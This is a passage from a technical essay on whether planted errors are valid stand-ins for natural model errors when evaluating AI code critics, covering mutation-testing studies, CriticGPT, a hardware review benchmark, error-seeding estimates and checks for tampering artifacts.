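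A critic that reads the code can tell the mutant from the misread function. The mutant still has separate variables called `longest` and `current`, which suggest that the programmer meant to track a run of days. The misread function contains no such clue. Behavioural measures therefore show whether two errors have the same effect, but a critic trained on one may still miss the other. These measures also need a program that can be run, so they don't work for essays, and a written proof would first have to be converted into a form that a computer can check.

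### How close mutants come to real bugs

In the classic study of this question, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For 73% of the faults, the test that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the existing tests had missed.

Just and colleagues judged that stronger versions of existing rules could have produced suitable mutants for 25 of the other 95 faults, for example by swapping two arguments or replacing a library function with a similar one. Another seven needed new rules. For the remaining 63, about 18% of all the faults, they found no obvious rule. Even so, test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code each suite ran. Mutants can therefore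 be useful for comparing test suites even though they don't cover every real bug.

However, sharing a failing test is a fairly weak form of resemblance. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) used a stricter scale, based on how many tests fail and why. Only 9.92% of the 32,002 mutants made with 31 rules were strongly coupled to one of 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

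Language models can make more varied changes than fixed rules can. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs. PIT and Major are rule-based tools, while the others ask a language model to write the mutants. LLMut, the researchers' own prompt, includes six examples of real bugs from a separate collection. The last column gives the share of mutants that fail all the tests that expose the real bug and no others:

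| Method | Real-bug detection rate | Coupling rate | Average Ochiai | Exact match on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 10.1% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 35.5% | 9.6% |
| BugFarm (DeepSeek-V3) | 58.9% | 48.0% | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| LLMorpheus (DeepSeek-V3) | 69.3% | 52.0% | 26.0% | 11.8% |
| LLMut (GPT-4o) | 89.9% | 50.6% | 56.2% | 6.8% |
| LLMut (DeepSeek-V3) | 91.1% | 50.8% | 59.8% | 11.2% |

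LLMut has a much higher detection rate than the rule-based tools, but it has little or no advantage on exact matches, where with GPT-4o it does worse than both of them. Its mutants overlap with many more real bugs, but any single mutant is hardly more likely to reproduce one. The average Ochiai can still be high because it gives every bug equal weight, however many mutants the bug has. Whether model-written mutants resemble real bugs better than rule-based ones therefore depends on the measure.

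Memorization could explain part of the lead, because 605 of the bugs are old enough for the models to have seen them in training. The other 246 come from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. On these, LLMut with GPT-4o detected 85% of the bugs and Major 56%, so the lead in detection remains. The lead in similarity is smaller on the contest bugs. The share of bugs with an average Ochiai of at least 0.8 was 73% for GPT-4o and 61% for Major, compared with 49% and 25% on the older bugs. Contest programs are also simpler, which may explain some of the change.

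Using a language model doesn't guarantee realistic bugs. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BugFarm, which finds the statements a code model attends to least and has a language model change only those. BugFarm is designed to make bugs that are hard to detect, and its bugs have a lower average Ochiai coefficient than those of either rule-based tool.

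Most model-written mutants are also small edits. Wang and colleagues counted how many elements each mutant changed in the program's syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from the code. 69% of Major's mutants and 46% of LLMut's with DeepSeek-V3 changed a single element, but 90% of LLMut's changed no more than two. Turning the correct `hot_spell` into the misread version takes a much larger edit. The comparison also kept only mutants from the code around each real bug. A team that plants errors for a critic doesn't know where a generator will go wrong, so it should expect lower coverage than in this comparison.

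### Newer methods and different kinds of failure

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, SMART. For each piece of code, SMART finds the most similar entries in a library of 130,000 real bugs and their fixes, and shows them to the model. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 13,760 mutants coupled to real bugs. Across 1,991 Java bugs, the average detection rate rose from 57.9% with LLMut to 92.6%, and the average Ochiai rose from 25.6% to 38.4%.

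Some of this gain comes from generating more mutants. In these tests, LLMut with GPT-4o detected only 30% of the bugs from open-source projects and 7% of the contest bugs, although the 2024 study had reported about 90% overall. GPT-4o returned only 14% of the requested mutants for the open-source bugs and 6% for the contest bugs, and a bug without mutants can't count as detected. The comparison is fairer with Qwen-2.5-32B, because both methods produced about 23,000 mutants for the open-source bugs. The detection rate still rose from 78% to 93%, so relevant examples and fine-tuning seem to help.

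Different methods of planting bugs can also have similar failure rates but cause different kinds of failure. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) planted bugs in OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, to test how it would respond. They used a rule-based tool and two language models that they had fine-tuned on 5,007 bugs from released Python projects. On the 37 functions that all three methods changed, the rule-based tool's bugs caused an observable failure in 19 runs, and the two models' bugs did so in 18 and 22.

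Twenty of those functions belonged to the service that manages virtual machines. Bugs from the two models crashed that service six and five times, while bugs from the rules crashed it once. The rules caused seven silent failures, in which an operation reports success but leaves something unusable, compared with two and four for the models. This is a little surprising, because the models had learned from bugs that developers overlooked, and a crash at start-up is hard to overlook. But the numbers are small, and De Rosa and colleagues didn't compare the planted bugs with natural ones in the same functions, so we can't tell from this experiment which method is more realistic.

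### Errors that people rarely make

The real bugs in these studies come from open-source projects and programming contests, so the results mainly show how well mutants resemble human errors. A critic of model-written code needs to find model errors, which may differ in kind from human ones.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to list the errors models make in code. It sorts the bugs in 333 faulty Python functions written by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex into ten patterns, including the misinterpretations and missing corner cases mentioned earlier. Several of the patterns, such as syntax errors and "silly mistakes", also appear in human code. Others are more typical of models, including calls to objects that don't exist, code biased by the wording or examples in the prompt, and features that nobody requested.

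In one case, Codex had to return the flags that a command-line parser accepts. It collected them correctly but then sorted them, which the request hadn't asked for, so the result was wrong. Tambon and colleagues think that a human developer would rarely do this. That seems plausible, but they labelled only model-written bugs, so they didn't measure how much the proportions of each kind of bug differ from those in human code. Two labellers initially agreed on 258 of the 333 bugs. The researchers couldn't calculate an agreement measure such as kappa, because a bug could have several labels and the list of patterns grew during the work.

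All three models behind these results are several generations old. Current models probably make far fewer syntax errors and leave fewer functions unfinished, so the old proportions are a poor target for planting errors. The sample also left out functions that depend on other parts of a project, because a model given only a short description couldn't have known what they needed. Coding agents now work on whole projects, where they can misunderstand how the parts fit together, and a taxonomy from 2024 may have no suitable category for such errors. The patterns are still useful as a checklist of errors to look for.

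Someone asked to insert a subtle bug will probably think of mistakes that people make, such as a wrong comparison or a missing check. They may not think to add an unrequested sort or call a nonexistent function with a plausible name, as a language model might. This may be one reason why the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT differed from ChatGPT's own.

People who try to plant realistic errors may not succeed. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared 38 real faults in a European Space Agency program with faults that ten people had planted in seven small programs, trying to make them as realistic as possible. On average, 14% of the available tests caught a given real fault, but only 3.5% caught a planted one. Part of the gap arose because the creators of the planted set had discarded faults that too many tests caught.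 Mutants were closer to the real faults in difficulty. In the space program, random sets of 100 tests caught on average 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. The study had real faults from only that program and compared only how hard faults were to catch, but it still gives reason to doubt a planter's sense of what looks natural.

A more reliable approach is to draw a natural error at random and ask the planter for another of the same type. Some types need more than a small edit. To plant a misreading, for example, the planter could correctly answer a slightly different request, such as one for the total number of hot days, and present the result as an answer to the original. The rest of the code would then fit the misreading, as it does when a generator misreads a request.

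Even when a model plants the bugs, they may differ from the errors it makes when trying to write correct code. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI add one bug each to programs from coding contests. The collection has 11,851 faulty programs, including 3,043 with only the original human bugs. The prompt listed five types of error, from input and output to functions, but set no quotas, so the models determined the proportions. The list comes from a survey of mistakes by people learning to program and has no separate type for misreading the request or calling a function that doesn't exist.

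Granger and colleagues acknowledge that natural model errors would be more realistic, but they injected errors because they consider natural ones infeasible to collect at scale. They say there is too little information about who or what wrote each piece of code, and many codebases are closed to researchers. That is a good reason when studying everyday software in which people and models have edited the same files, but a weaker one for contest problems, which come with tests. A team could have GPT-5 attempt the same problems and compare the errors in its failed programs with the injected ones. A strong model might fail too rarely to fill a large dataset, but a few hundred failures would show whether the five types and their proportions are realistic.

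## Comparing how hard the errors are to find

Two sets of errors can have the same mix of types and still differ in how easily a critic finds them. Researchers therefore have to measure subtlety separately from type, and they shouldn't confuse it with severity, which is how much harm an error does.

Suppose someone takes the correct version of `hot_spell` and moves the line that updates `longest` into the `else` branch. The function now records a hot spell only after it has ended, so it returns 0 for a week that stays above 30 degrees. This error is severe, and also subtle because each line still looks sensible. A misspelt comment is easy to spot and does no harm. A team can measure subtlety by counting how many reviewers miss an error, and severity by telling people what the error is and asking how much damage it would do.

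### Hard for whom?

An error that one reader misses may be obvious to another. One circuit in *RTLReviewBench* was supposed to change state only when its clock ticked, but the faulty version had a reset that acted immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed this error, although it caught the other 113 faulty circuits in the main test set. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also overlooked the reset, but they rejected the circuit because of a construct that the hardware language allows. The scoring counted both rejections as catches.

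People and models also find different errors hard to catch. McAleese and colleagues report that both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human contractors, even though the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries. A bug that depends on an obscure library function may be hard for a contractor to find but easy for a model trained on the documentation.

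Even models trained on similar data can disagree. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

Readers agree more about which *types* of error are hard to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in step-by-step reasoning about images and showed it to people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both groups had more trouble with missing premises than with contradictions or invented facts. This makes sense because a missing premise leaves nothing on the page to object to. But two readers who both struggle with missing premises can still overlook different ones.

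The number of errors a model misses can also depend on the prompt. In *RTLReviewBench*, GPT-4.1 mini missed 3 of 114 faulty circuits when it had to give its verdict first, but 16 of the same 114 when it was asked to reason step by step before the verdict. When it gave its verdict first, it also rejected 61 of the 114 correct circuits, compared with 21 when it reasoned first, so it had probably rejected many faulty circuits without noticing what was wrong with them.

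A reviewer's miss rate can be roughly corrected for its tendency to reject code for unrelated reasons. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a bug with probability *m* and independently rejects the code for some unrelated reason with probability *f*. Its measured miss rate is then *m*(1 − *f*). On a subset of 42 circuits, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 mini each missed two natural bugs, but Haiku rejected one of the 42 correct circuits and GPT-4.1 mini rejected 23. Estimating *f* from those rejections gives an *m* of about 2/41 = 5% for Haiku and 2/19 = 11% for GPT-4.1 mini. The bugs were therefore probably harder for GPT-4.1 mini to find, even though the measured miss rates were identical.

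### Matching the task and the reviewers

A fair comparison uses the same tasks and reviewers for both kinds of error. For each request, a team collects one correct answer, one answer with a natural error and one with a planted error. The same reviewers judge each answer separately, with the same prompt, and don't know where it came from. An unusually difficult request then affects both kinds of error. The team uses the correct answers to measure how often reviewers object to code with no errors.

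Suppose one reviewer judges both faulty answers to 100 requests:

| | Catches the planted error | Misses the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| **Catches the natural error** | 75 | 5 |
| **Misses the natural error** | 15 | 5 |

The reviewer missed 20% of the natural errors and 10% of the planted ones. Only the requests where it caught one error and missed the other can show which kind is harder to find. There were 20 of these, and it missed the natural error in 15 and the planted error in 5. If the two kinds were equally hard to find, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time (McNemar's test).

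The code around a natural error and a planted one can differ even when the request is the same. A natural error usually appears in an answer written by a generator, while a planted one may appear in a reference solution written by an expert. If reviewers find the planted error more easily, the cleaner code around it could be the reason. To rule this out, the team could repair the generator's answer with as few changes as possible and plant the new error in the repaired version.

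Two errors can make a program fail in the same way and still differ in difficulty. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to repair 15 real security flaws in Java programs and 41 artificial ones. A small language model had made the artificial flaws by altering repaired code, and the dataset included only the roughly 4% of candidates that reproduced the original failure, including its exception message. Eight of the 15 real flaws (53%) were repaired by at least one model, compared with 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%).

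Some of this gap comes from uneven sampling, because 17 of the 31 artificial flaws that no model repaired were variants of two real ones. The models may also have seen the published repairs of the real flaws during training. The prompt told them that the code was vulnerable, so the experiment measured how hard the flaws were to repair, not to notice. Still, a team that matches errors by the tests they fail should also measure how difficult the errors are.

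### Natural bugs and mutants in 42 hardware designs

The most direct comparison for critics comes from *RTLReviewBench*, which Yasir Mahmud built to test whether models can review hardware designs without running them. Each model sees a specification and one circuit description written in Verilog, and must call the description correct or buggy, or abstain. For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a mutant of that version, and a natural bug, which was a failed attempt by a Qwen2.5-Coder model to write the circuit.

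Twelve models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta reviewed every version, which gives 12 × 42 = 504 reviews of each kind:

| | Natural bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed by all 12 models together | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Bugs missed without Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
| Correct versions rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models missed about three times as many natural bugs (28) as mutants (nine). Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest at catching bugs, accounts for nine of the missed natural bugs and four of the missed mutants, but the ratio is no smaller without it. Ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than mutants, one missed the same number of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs.

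The correct version of the code was the same in both conditions, so its rejection rates can't show whether planted errors resemble natural ones. They do indicate how much the results vary by chance. The rejection rate hardly changed for the 12 models together, but o4-mini rejected six of the 42 correct versions in one condition and three in the other. It missed three natural bugs and no mutants, which is also a difference of three. The result for any single model is therefore weak evidence, and none of the 12 shows a significant difference in overall accuracy after correcting for 12 comparisons.

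### How much the hardware result supports

For all 12 models together, McNemar's test gives a probability below 0.001 that a gap this large would arise by chance. But the test treats the 504 pairs of reviews as independent, although they cover only 42 designs. If one natural bug is subtle, several models may miss it, and the test counts each miss as separate evidence. A better analysis would resample whole designs, keeping each design's reviews together. Mahmud released the models' responses, so other researchers could do this.

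Labeling mistakes could also have a large effect. In six of the benchmark's original 120 pairs, the "buggy" circuit worked the same way as the correct one and failed its test only because of how the simulator handled delays or starting values. Reviewers who accepted these circuits were right, but their acceptances accounted for 59 of the 118 missed bugs. Mahmud found the six pairs by inspecting circuits that had failed only narrowly, and removed them before comparing natural bugs with mutants.

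One more such pair among the 42 could add up to 12 false misses to the natural bugs' total. The gap is 19 misses, so two undetected pairs could account for it. There is no particular reason to think they exist, but Mahmud didn't formally check whether each buggy circuit behaves differently from the correct one. Both the natural bugs and the mutants came from an earlier benchmark. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026) describes that benchmark and recommends that such benchmarks state how they treat resets, starting values and unknown values, and report the cases that a test can't decide.

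The choice of mutants matters too. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses came from edits that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Models missed these edits in 5.0% of reviews, close to the 5.6% for natural bugs on the 42 shared designs. They never missed a swapped logical operator in 132 reviews. A set of only swapped conditionals might have shown almost no gap between mutants and natural bugs, although six misses are too few to be sure.

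All these mutants were also single edits to reference solutions that the reviewing models may have seen in training. A model that has memorized the original may detect a changed symbol more easily than a fault in unfamiliar code. The result is good evidence against using simple mutants to measure how many bugs a reviewer misses, but it doesn't show that bugs planted by a person or a language model would be as easy to find.

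Finally, the main score counts a correct verdict even if the explanation is wrong. Mahmud checked the explanations for the main set of 114 faulty circuits and found that 94% of the correct rejections named the actual defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty circuits and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The check didn't cover the mutants, so the gap could be larger or smaller if critics had to say what is wrong.

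### Why CriticGPT's planted bugs were harder

In the CriticGPT comparison, by contrast, human reviewers wrote comprehensive critiques less often for the planted bugs than for the natural bugs in OpenAI's test set. Raters also considered the planted bugs more severe.

These two measures aren't fully independent. A critique counted as comprehensive if it missed no "clear and severe" problem, so a reviewer could overlook a minor bug and still get a good rating. If the planted bugs were more severe, reviewers would get lower ratings on them even if both sets were equally easy to overlook. It would be better to compare how often reviewers find the known bug at each level of severity.

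The way OpenAI selected the bugs probably matters more. The natural bugs were all ones that someone had already noticed, while each planted bug was supposed to be one that a critic missed at least once in three attempts. Suppose that before selection, both sets were half easy errors and half hard ones, and that any reader, human or model, catches an easy error 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time.

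- **Natural errors:** The first rater catches four easy errors for every hard one, so 80% of the collected errors are easy. A second person will catch 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them.
- **Planted errors:** A critic misses an easy error at least once in three attempts 49% of the time and a hard one 99% of the time. About a third of the errors that pass this test are easy, and a person will catch 40% of them.

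Selection alone would produce a gap of 28 percentage points between sets that began with the same errors. The actual effect at OpenAI was probably different, because contractors didn't always follow the rule, and people and critics find different errors hard to catch. But the example shows why we can't use the comparison to determine whether planting itself makes bugs harder to find.

ChatGPT also made errors that people had not caught. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some raters may have accepted bad criticism, but the first raters had probably missed a good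 number of real errors. A test set made of errors that people had already noticed could not have included these.

Natural errors, made by a model trying to solve the problem, can be hard for critics to find as well. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized model didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had used far more computation to find the solutions than to criticise them. Current critics would probably do better.

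The hardware and CriticGPT results are compatible because the two studies selected their bugs differently. Mahmud compared simple mutants, which nobody had selected for subtlety, with natural bugs that a test had exposed, whether or not a person would have noticed them. The natural bugs were harder to find. OpenAI compared natural bugs that a person had noticed with planted bugs designed to escape notice, and the planted bugs were harder to find. In both studies, the harder bugs were the ones selected in a way that favoured obvious bugs less.

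### Estimating how many errors remain

Differences in difficulty matter most when someone uses planted errors to estimate how many natural errors a reviewer has missed. This is the 1970s method of seeding programs with known bugs, which Harlan Mills proposed. If testers find *s* of *S* planted errors and *n* natural ones, the estimated total number of natural errors is

*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*.

If testers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 60 natural ones, they would estimate that there are 75 natural errors, with 15 still to find. But if they found only 40% of the natural errors, there were 150, with 90 still to find. Their estimate would be too low by a factor of two for the total and by a factor of six for the errors still to find.

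Even when a reviewer catches almost everything, people can badly underestimate how many errors remain. In *RTLReviewBench*, the 12 models made 495 catches in 504 reviews of mutants and 476 in 504 reviews of natural bugs. Someone who applied the mutant catch rate to the natural bugs would estimate 476 × 504 / 495 = 485 natural bugs, counting each review separately, and conclude that the models had missed about nine, when they had missed 28.

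*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tests the assumption that planted and natural errors are about equally hard to find. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs, written by different people for the same task, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran on average before it failed. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption.

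That is fairly weak support, because two sets can cover the same range and still have different averages. Also, an error that rarely makes a program fail may still be obvious to someone reading the code. The experiment did show that errors of the same type can differ in difficulty, and that a planted error sometimes corrects a natural one. For example, if a generator mistakenly writes `>=` in `hot_spell`, a tool that changes it to `>` fixes the function but records the change as a new bug.

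One way to allow for uneven difficulty is to estimate the number of easy and hard errors separately. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted errors are easy and testers find 38 of them, while the other 10 are hard and testers find two. Testers also find 60 natural errors, of which 38 are easy and 22 are hard. The estimate is then 38 / 0.95 = 40 easy natural errors and 22 / 0.2 = 110 hard ones, or 150 altogether, compared with 75 from the pooled calculation. This works only if the planted errors in each group are as hard to find as the natural ones, and if there are enough hard planted errors to measure how often testers find them. Ten is too few, because if testers found three of them instead of two, the estimate would fall from 150 to 113.

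## Checking for traces of tampering

Planted errors can match natural errors in kind and difficulty and still be a poor substitute for them. Editing an answer can leave a tampering artifact, a trace that lets a critic detect the error without identifying what is wrong. A critic that learns to look for these traces will do well on planted errors but miss natural ones, which don't have them.

### How editing leaves traces

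Suppose a generator writes the correct `hot_spell` with the comment "only count days above 30" beside the comparison. If an editor changes `>` to `>=` but forgets to update the comment, the comment no longer matches the code. A detector can spot this mismatch without knowing what the user asked for. The misread function would probably not have this mismatch, because its comments would match the misreading too.

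Edited calculations have the same problem. Suppose an editor changes the first result in "12 × 4 = 48, and 48 + 2 = 50" to 46. The second step still starts from 48, which no longer matches the first result. A model that had miscalculated would probably have continued with 46 and ended up with 48. A reader can catch the planted error just by comparing two numbers, but would have to multiply 12 by 4 to catch the natural one.

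Editors also have their own habits, such as leaving out the spaces around an operator. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), on bugs injected to test automatic bug-finding tools, mentions variable names that a program has obviously generated and data flows that don't fit the rest of the code. Language models can leave even plainer signs, sometimes including text that points out the planted mistake. *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants bugs in machine-learning code and rates their realism from 1 to 5. The bugs rated 1 are open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it. Those rated 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes, such as replacing a standard activation function with a less suitable one.

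Some traces show up only across a whole collection. If 60% of the planted errors are in step 4, a critic that always names step 4 will locate 60% of them without reading the answers. If every answer contains exactly one error, a critic can learn to report one error and stop, and it will then report one in correct answers too.

### Four kinds of answer

Whether someone edited an answer and whether the answer is wrong are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

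| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited** | Planted error: `>` changed to `>=` | Harmless edit: `current += 1` rewritten as `current = current + 1` |
| **Unedited** | Natural error: the misread `hot_spell` | The correct `hot_spell` as the generator wrote it |

Many test sets contain only planted errors and untouched correct answers. Every wrong answer in them is edited and every right answer is not. Imagine a detector that knows nothing about programming but recognises every edit, and calls an answer wrong whenever it sees one. Its score depends entirely on which answers are in the test:

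| Test set | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| 100 planted errors, 100 untouched correct answers | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| 100 natural errors, 100 untouched correct answers | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 100 planted errors, 100 harmless edits | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 100 natural errors, 100 harmless edits | 0 of 200 (0%) |

A detector that recognised every error and ignored the editing would score 100% on all four.

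Requiring the critic to explain the error helps less than one might hope, because a critic that notices something odd about the `>=` can easily guess that it should be `>`.

### Training a classifier to spot tampering

The simplest check is to train a classifier on edited and unedited answers and see whether it can tell new ones apart. Both versions of an answer should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may detect an edit only because it was trained on the original.

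McAleese and colleagues ran this check on the bugs that contractors had inserted for CriticGPT. They trained language models of several sizes, called discriminators, on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a piece of code was good. The test contained equal amounts of tampered and untouched code, so guessing would be right half the time. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better.

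The small models' difficulty is reassuring, because even a small model can learn to spot missing spaces or a stock phrase. The larger models' success is ambiguous, because they may have noticed the editing or understood the bugs. A larger model is probably better both at understanding code and at predicting which token the generator would have written, so an unlikely token stands out more. The training data add to the ambiguity. To make the discriminators as accurate as possible, the researchers included a lot of other good and bad code, which may have taught the models about bugs in general.

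Critics still caught about 54% of the bugs in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. The discriminator had detected nothing suspicious in those cases, so this is decent evidence that the critics didn't rely only on the traces it had learned. The obvious alternative is that they understood the bugs, but they had trained on bugs from the same contractors and could have learned other traces. It would help to compare the 54% with the critics' catch rate on bugs that the discriminator detected easily.

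McAleese and colleagues also ran this experiment to learn how often a model detects that an answer is bad but fails to explain why, a gap that Saunders and colleagues had studied in summaries. Critics often succeeded where the discriminator failed, so McAleese and colleagues concluded that training a discriminator doesn't draw out all the information a model has about an answer.

### Comparing planted errors with natural ones

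A team can check for traces of tampering by asking people or models to tell answers with planted errors from answers with natural ones. Because both groups of answers are wrong, understanding the error is less help in telling them apart. Judges who succeed may still be relying on differences in the kind or difficulty of the errors instead of a trace, so the team should match the two groups on both as far as possible.

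*WitnessGym* (2026), a test in which coding agents have to write code that exposes a bug, compares 700 injected bugs with 700 historical bugs from the same projects, matched for edit size. GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw pairs of code changes, one of each type, and chose the more realistic one. They picked the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively. To check that the models could notice traces of tampering, the researchers added conspicuous ones to 100 of the injected bugs. The models then picked the historical bug 92.0% and 84.5% of the time.

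That is good evidence against obvious traces, but subtler ones could remain. The researchers only prompted the two models, and a classifier trained for the task might find a pattern that neither model detected. The models also received only the changed lines, so they couldn't have detected a mismatch with code elsewhere in the file. The historical bugs came from the projects' own past, so the result doesn't show whether the injected bugs resemble a language model's mistakes.

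People don't do much better. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience judged whether bugs were real or synthetic, and were right in 55% of 377 answers. The paper concludes that the synthetic bugs are hard to distinguish from real ones. That seems fair, but if the answers were independent, guessing would do this well only about 3% of the time, so the participants may have noticed something that helped them a little.

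A test can also fail to find a difference because the sample is too small. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test for tools that check citations, compared synthetic false citations with real ones on title length, number of authors and year, and found no significant difference in six of nine categories. The researchers warn that this doesn't show the two are equivalent, because each category had only about 5 to 20 real examples. A better approach is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out. *WitnessGym* did this by requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for accuracy to lie between 45% and 55%.

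### Hiding part of the input

Another way to look for traces is to withhold information that a detector needs to do the task properly. If the detector still succeeds, it must be using something else.

This check has a well-known precedent in natural language inference, a task in which a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It did well, even though it should only have been able to guess without the premise.

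The reason was how people had written the hypotheses. One crowd worker, asked to contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks". Many workers used negation, so words such as "not" and "nobody" became signs of a contradiction. For hypotheses that neither followed from the premise nor contradicted it, workers often gave the action a purpose, such as providing for the woman's family. Poliak and colleagues described the same problem in 2018 and called it hypothesis-only bias, the term *HypoNLI* adopted in 2020.

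Having a language model write the sentences doesn't solve this. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict the labels of model-written hypotheses without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, so different models may produce similar patterns.

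To check for traces of tampering in a code critic's data, a team can show a classifier the code without the user's request. Whether `hot_spell` should use `>` or `>=` depends on whether the user counts a day of exactly 30 degrees as hot, which the classifier can't determine from the code alone. If it still separates the planted `>=` from the original `>`, it must have found a trace. For example, editors may change `>` to `>=` more often than the reverse, making `>=` more common in the wrong answers.

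Current collections of factual errors fail this kind of check too. In HaluBench, a detector must decide whether a given text supports an answer. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that a classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.84 from the answers alone. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers filtered HaluBench before using it.

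Filtering out revealing pairs can work well. Namjoo and colleagues (2026) used six features of an answer, based on negation, hedging and length, to separate right from wrong answers in the TruthfulQA test. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that their classifier scored 0.715 without access to the questions. After they removed the pairs whose features most clearly revealed the right answer, the score fell to 0.528, and the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

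Not every surface pattern comes from editing. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer when a Mistral model wrote them in response to ordinary questions. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found a larger gap in 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, where the false ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0, though this looks like an artifact of how someone built the collection. A critic that relies on length isn't detecting the error itself in either case, but it may still work on natural errors. The team should therefore run the same classifier on natural errors before attributing the pattern to editing.

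A test that hides part of the input can also miss traces. A classifier that sees only the comments or only the code can't detect that a comment doesn't fit the code. Other errors can be found from partial input even if tampering left no trace. For example, a missing check for an empty list can be obvious from the code, so finding it without the request doesn't show that there was a trace.

### Adding harmless edits

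A more direct check is to have the same editors change correct answers without breaking them. If a critic flags many of these answers but few untouched ones, it is reacting to the editing. A team can also train a classifier to separate these harmlessly edited answers from untouched correct ones. Both groups are correct, so the classifier can't tell them apart by finding bugs.

The harmless edits should resemble the harmful ones. An easy edit, such as rewriting `current += 1`, may leave a different trace from changing a comparison. The match is closer if an editor takes an answer in which the generator mistakenly wrote `>=` and corrects it to `>`. That edit is the same size and in the same place as the planted one, and it can leave the same sort of outdated comment. The team should test every edited answer to confirm that it works.

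With some assumptions, harmless edits also allow a team to estimate how much of a critic's recall comes from real understanding. Suppose a critic flags an answer if it notices the editing, with probability *e*, or if it recognises the error, with probability *u*, and that these happen independently. It never flags an untouched correct answer. It will then flag a share *H* = *e* of the harmless edits and a share

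*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*)

of the planted errors. If it flags 60% of the harmless edits and 80% of the planted errors, then

*u* = 1 − (1 − *P*) / (1 − *H*) = 1 − 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

The critic catches 80% of the planted errors but recognises the actual mistake in only half of them. Its accuracy would be 90% on a test with equal numbers of planted errors and untouched correct answers, but 75% if the planted errors were replaced with natural ones of the same difficulty.

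*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control with images. It measures how a model's answers change when an image editor removes an object. Because the editor might also alter the rest of the picture, the researchers had it process the same 500 images with an instruction to change nothing. In one of two prompting conditions, this "no-op" edit shifted the model's answer probabilities by an average of 0.035 (total variation distance), and removing the object shifted them by 0.061 more. Editing alone therefore produced a shift about a third as large as the full effect.

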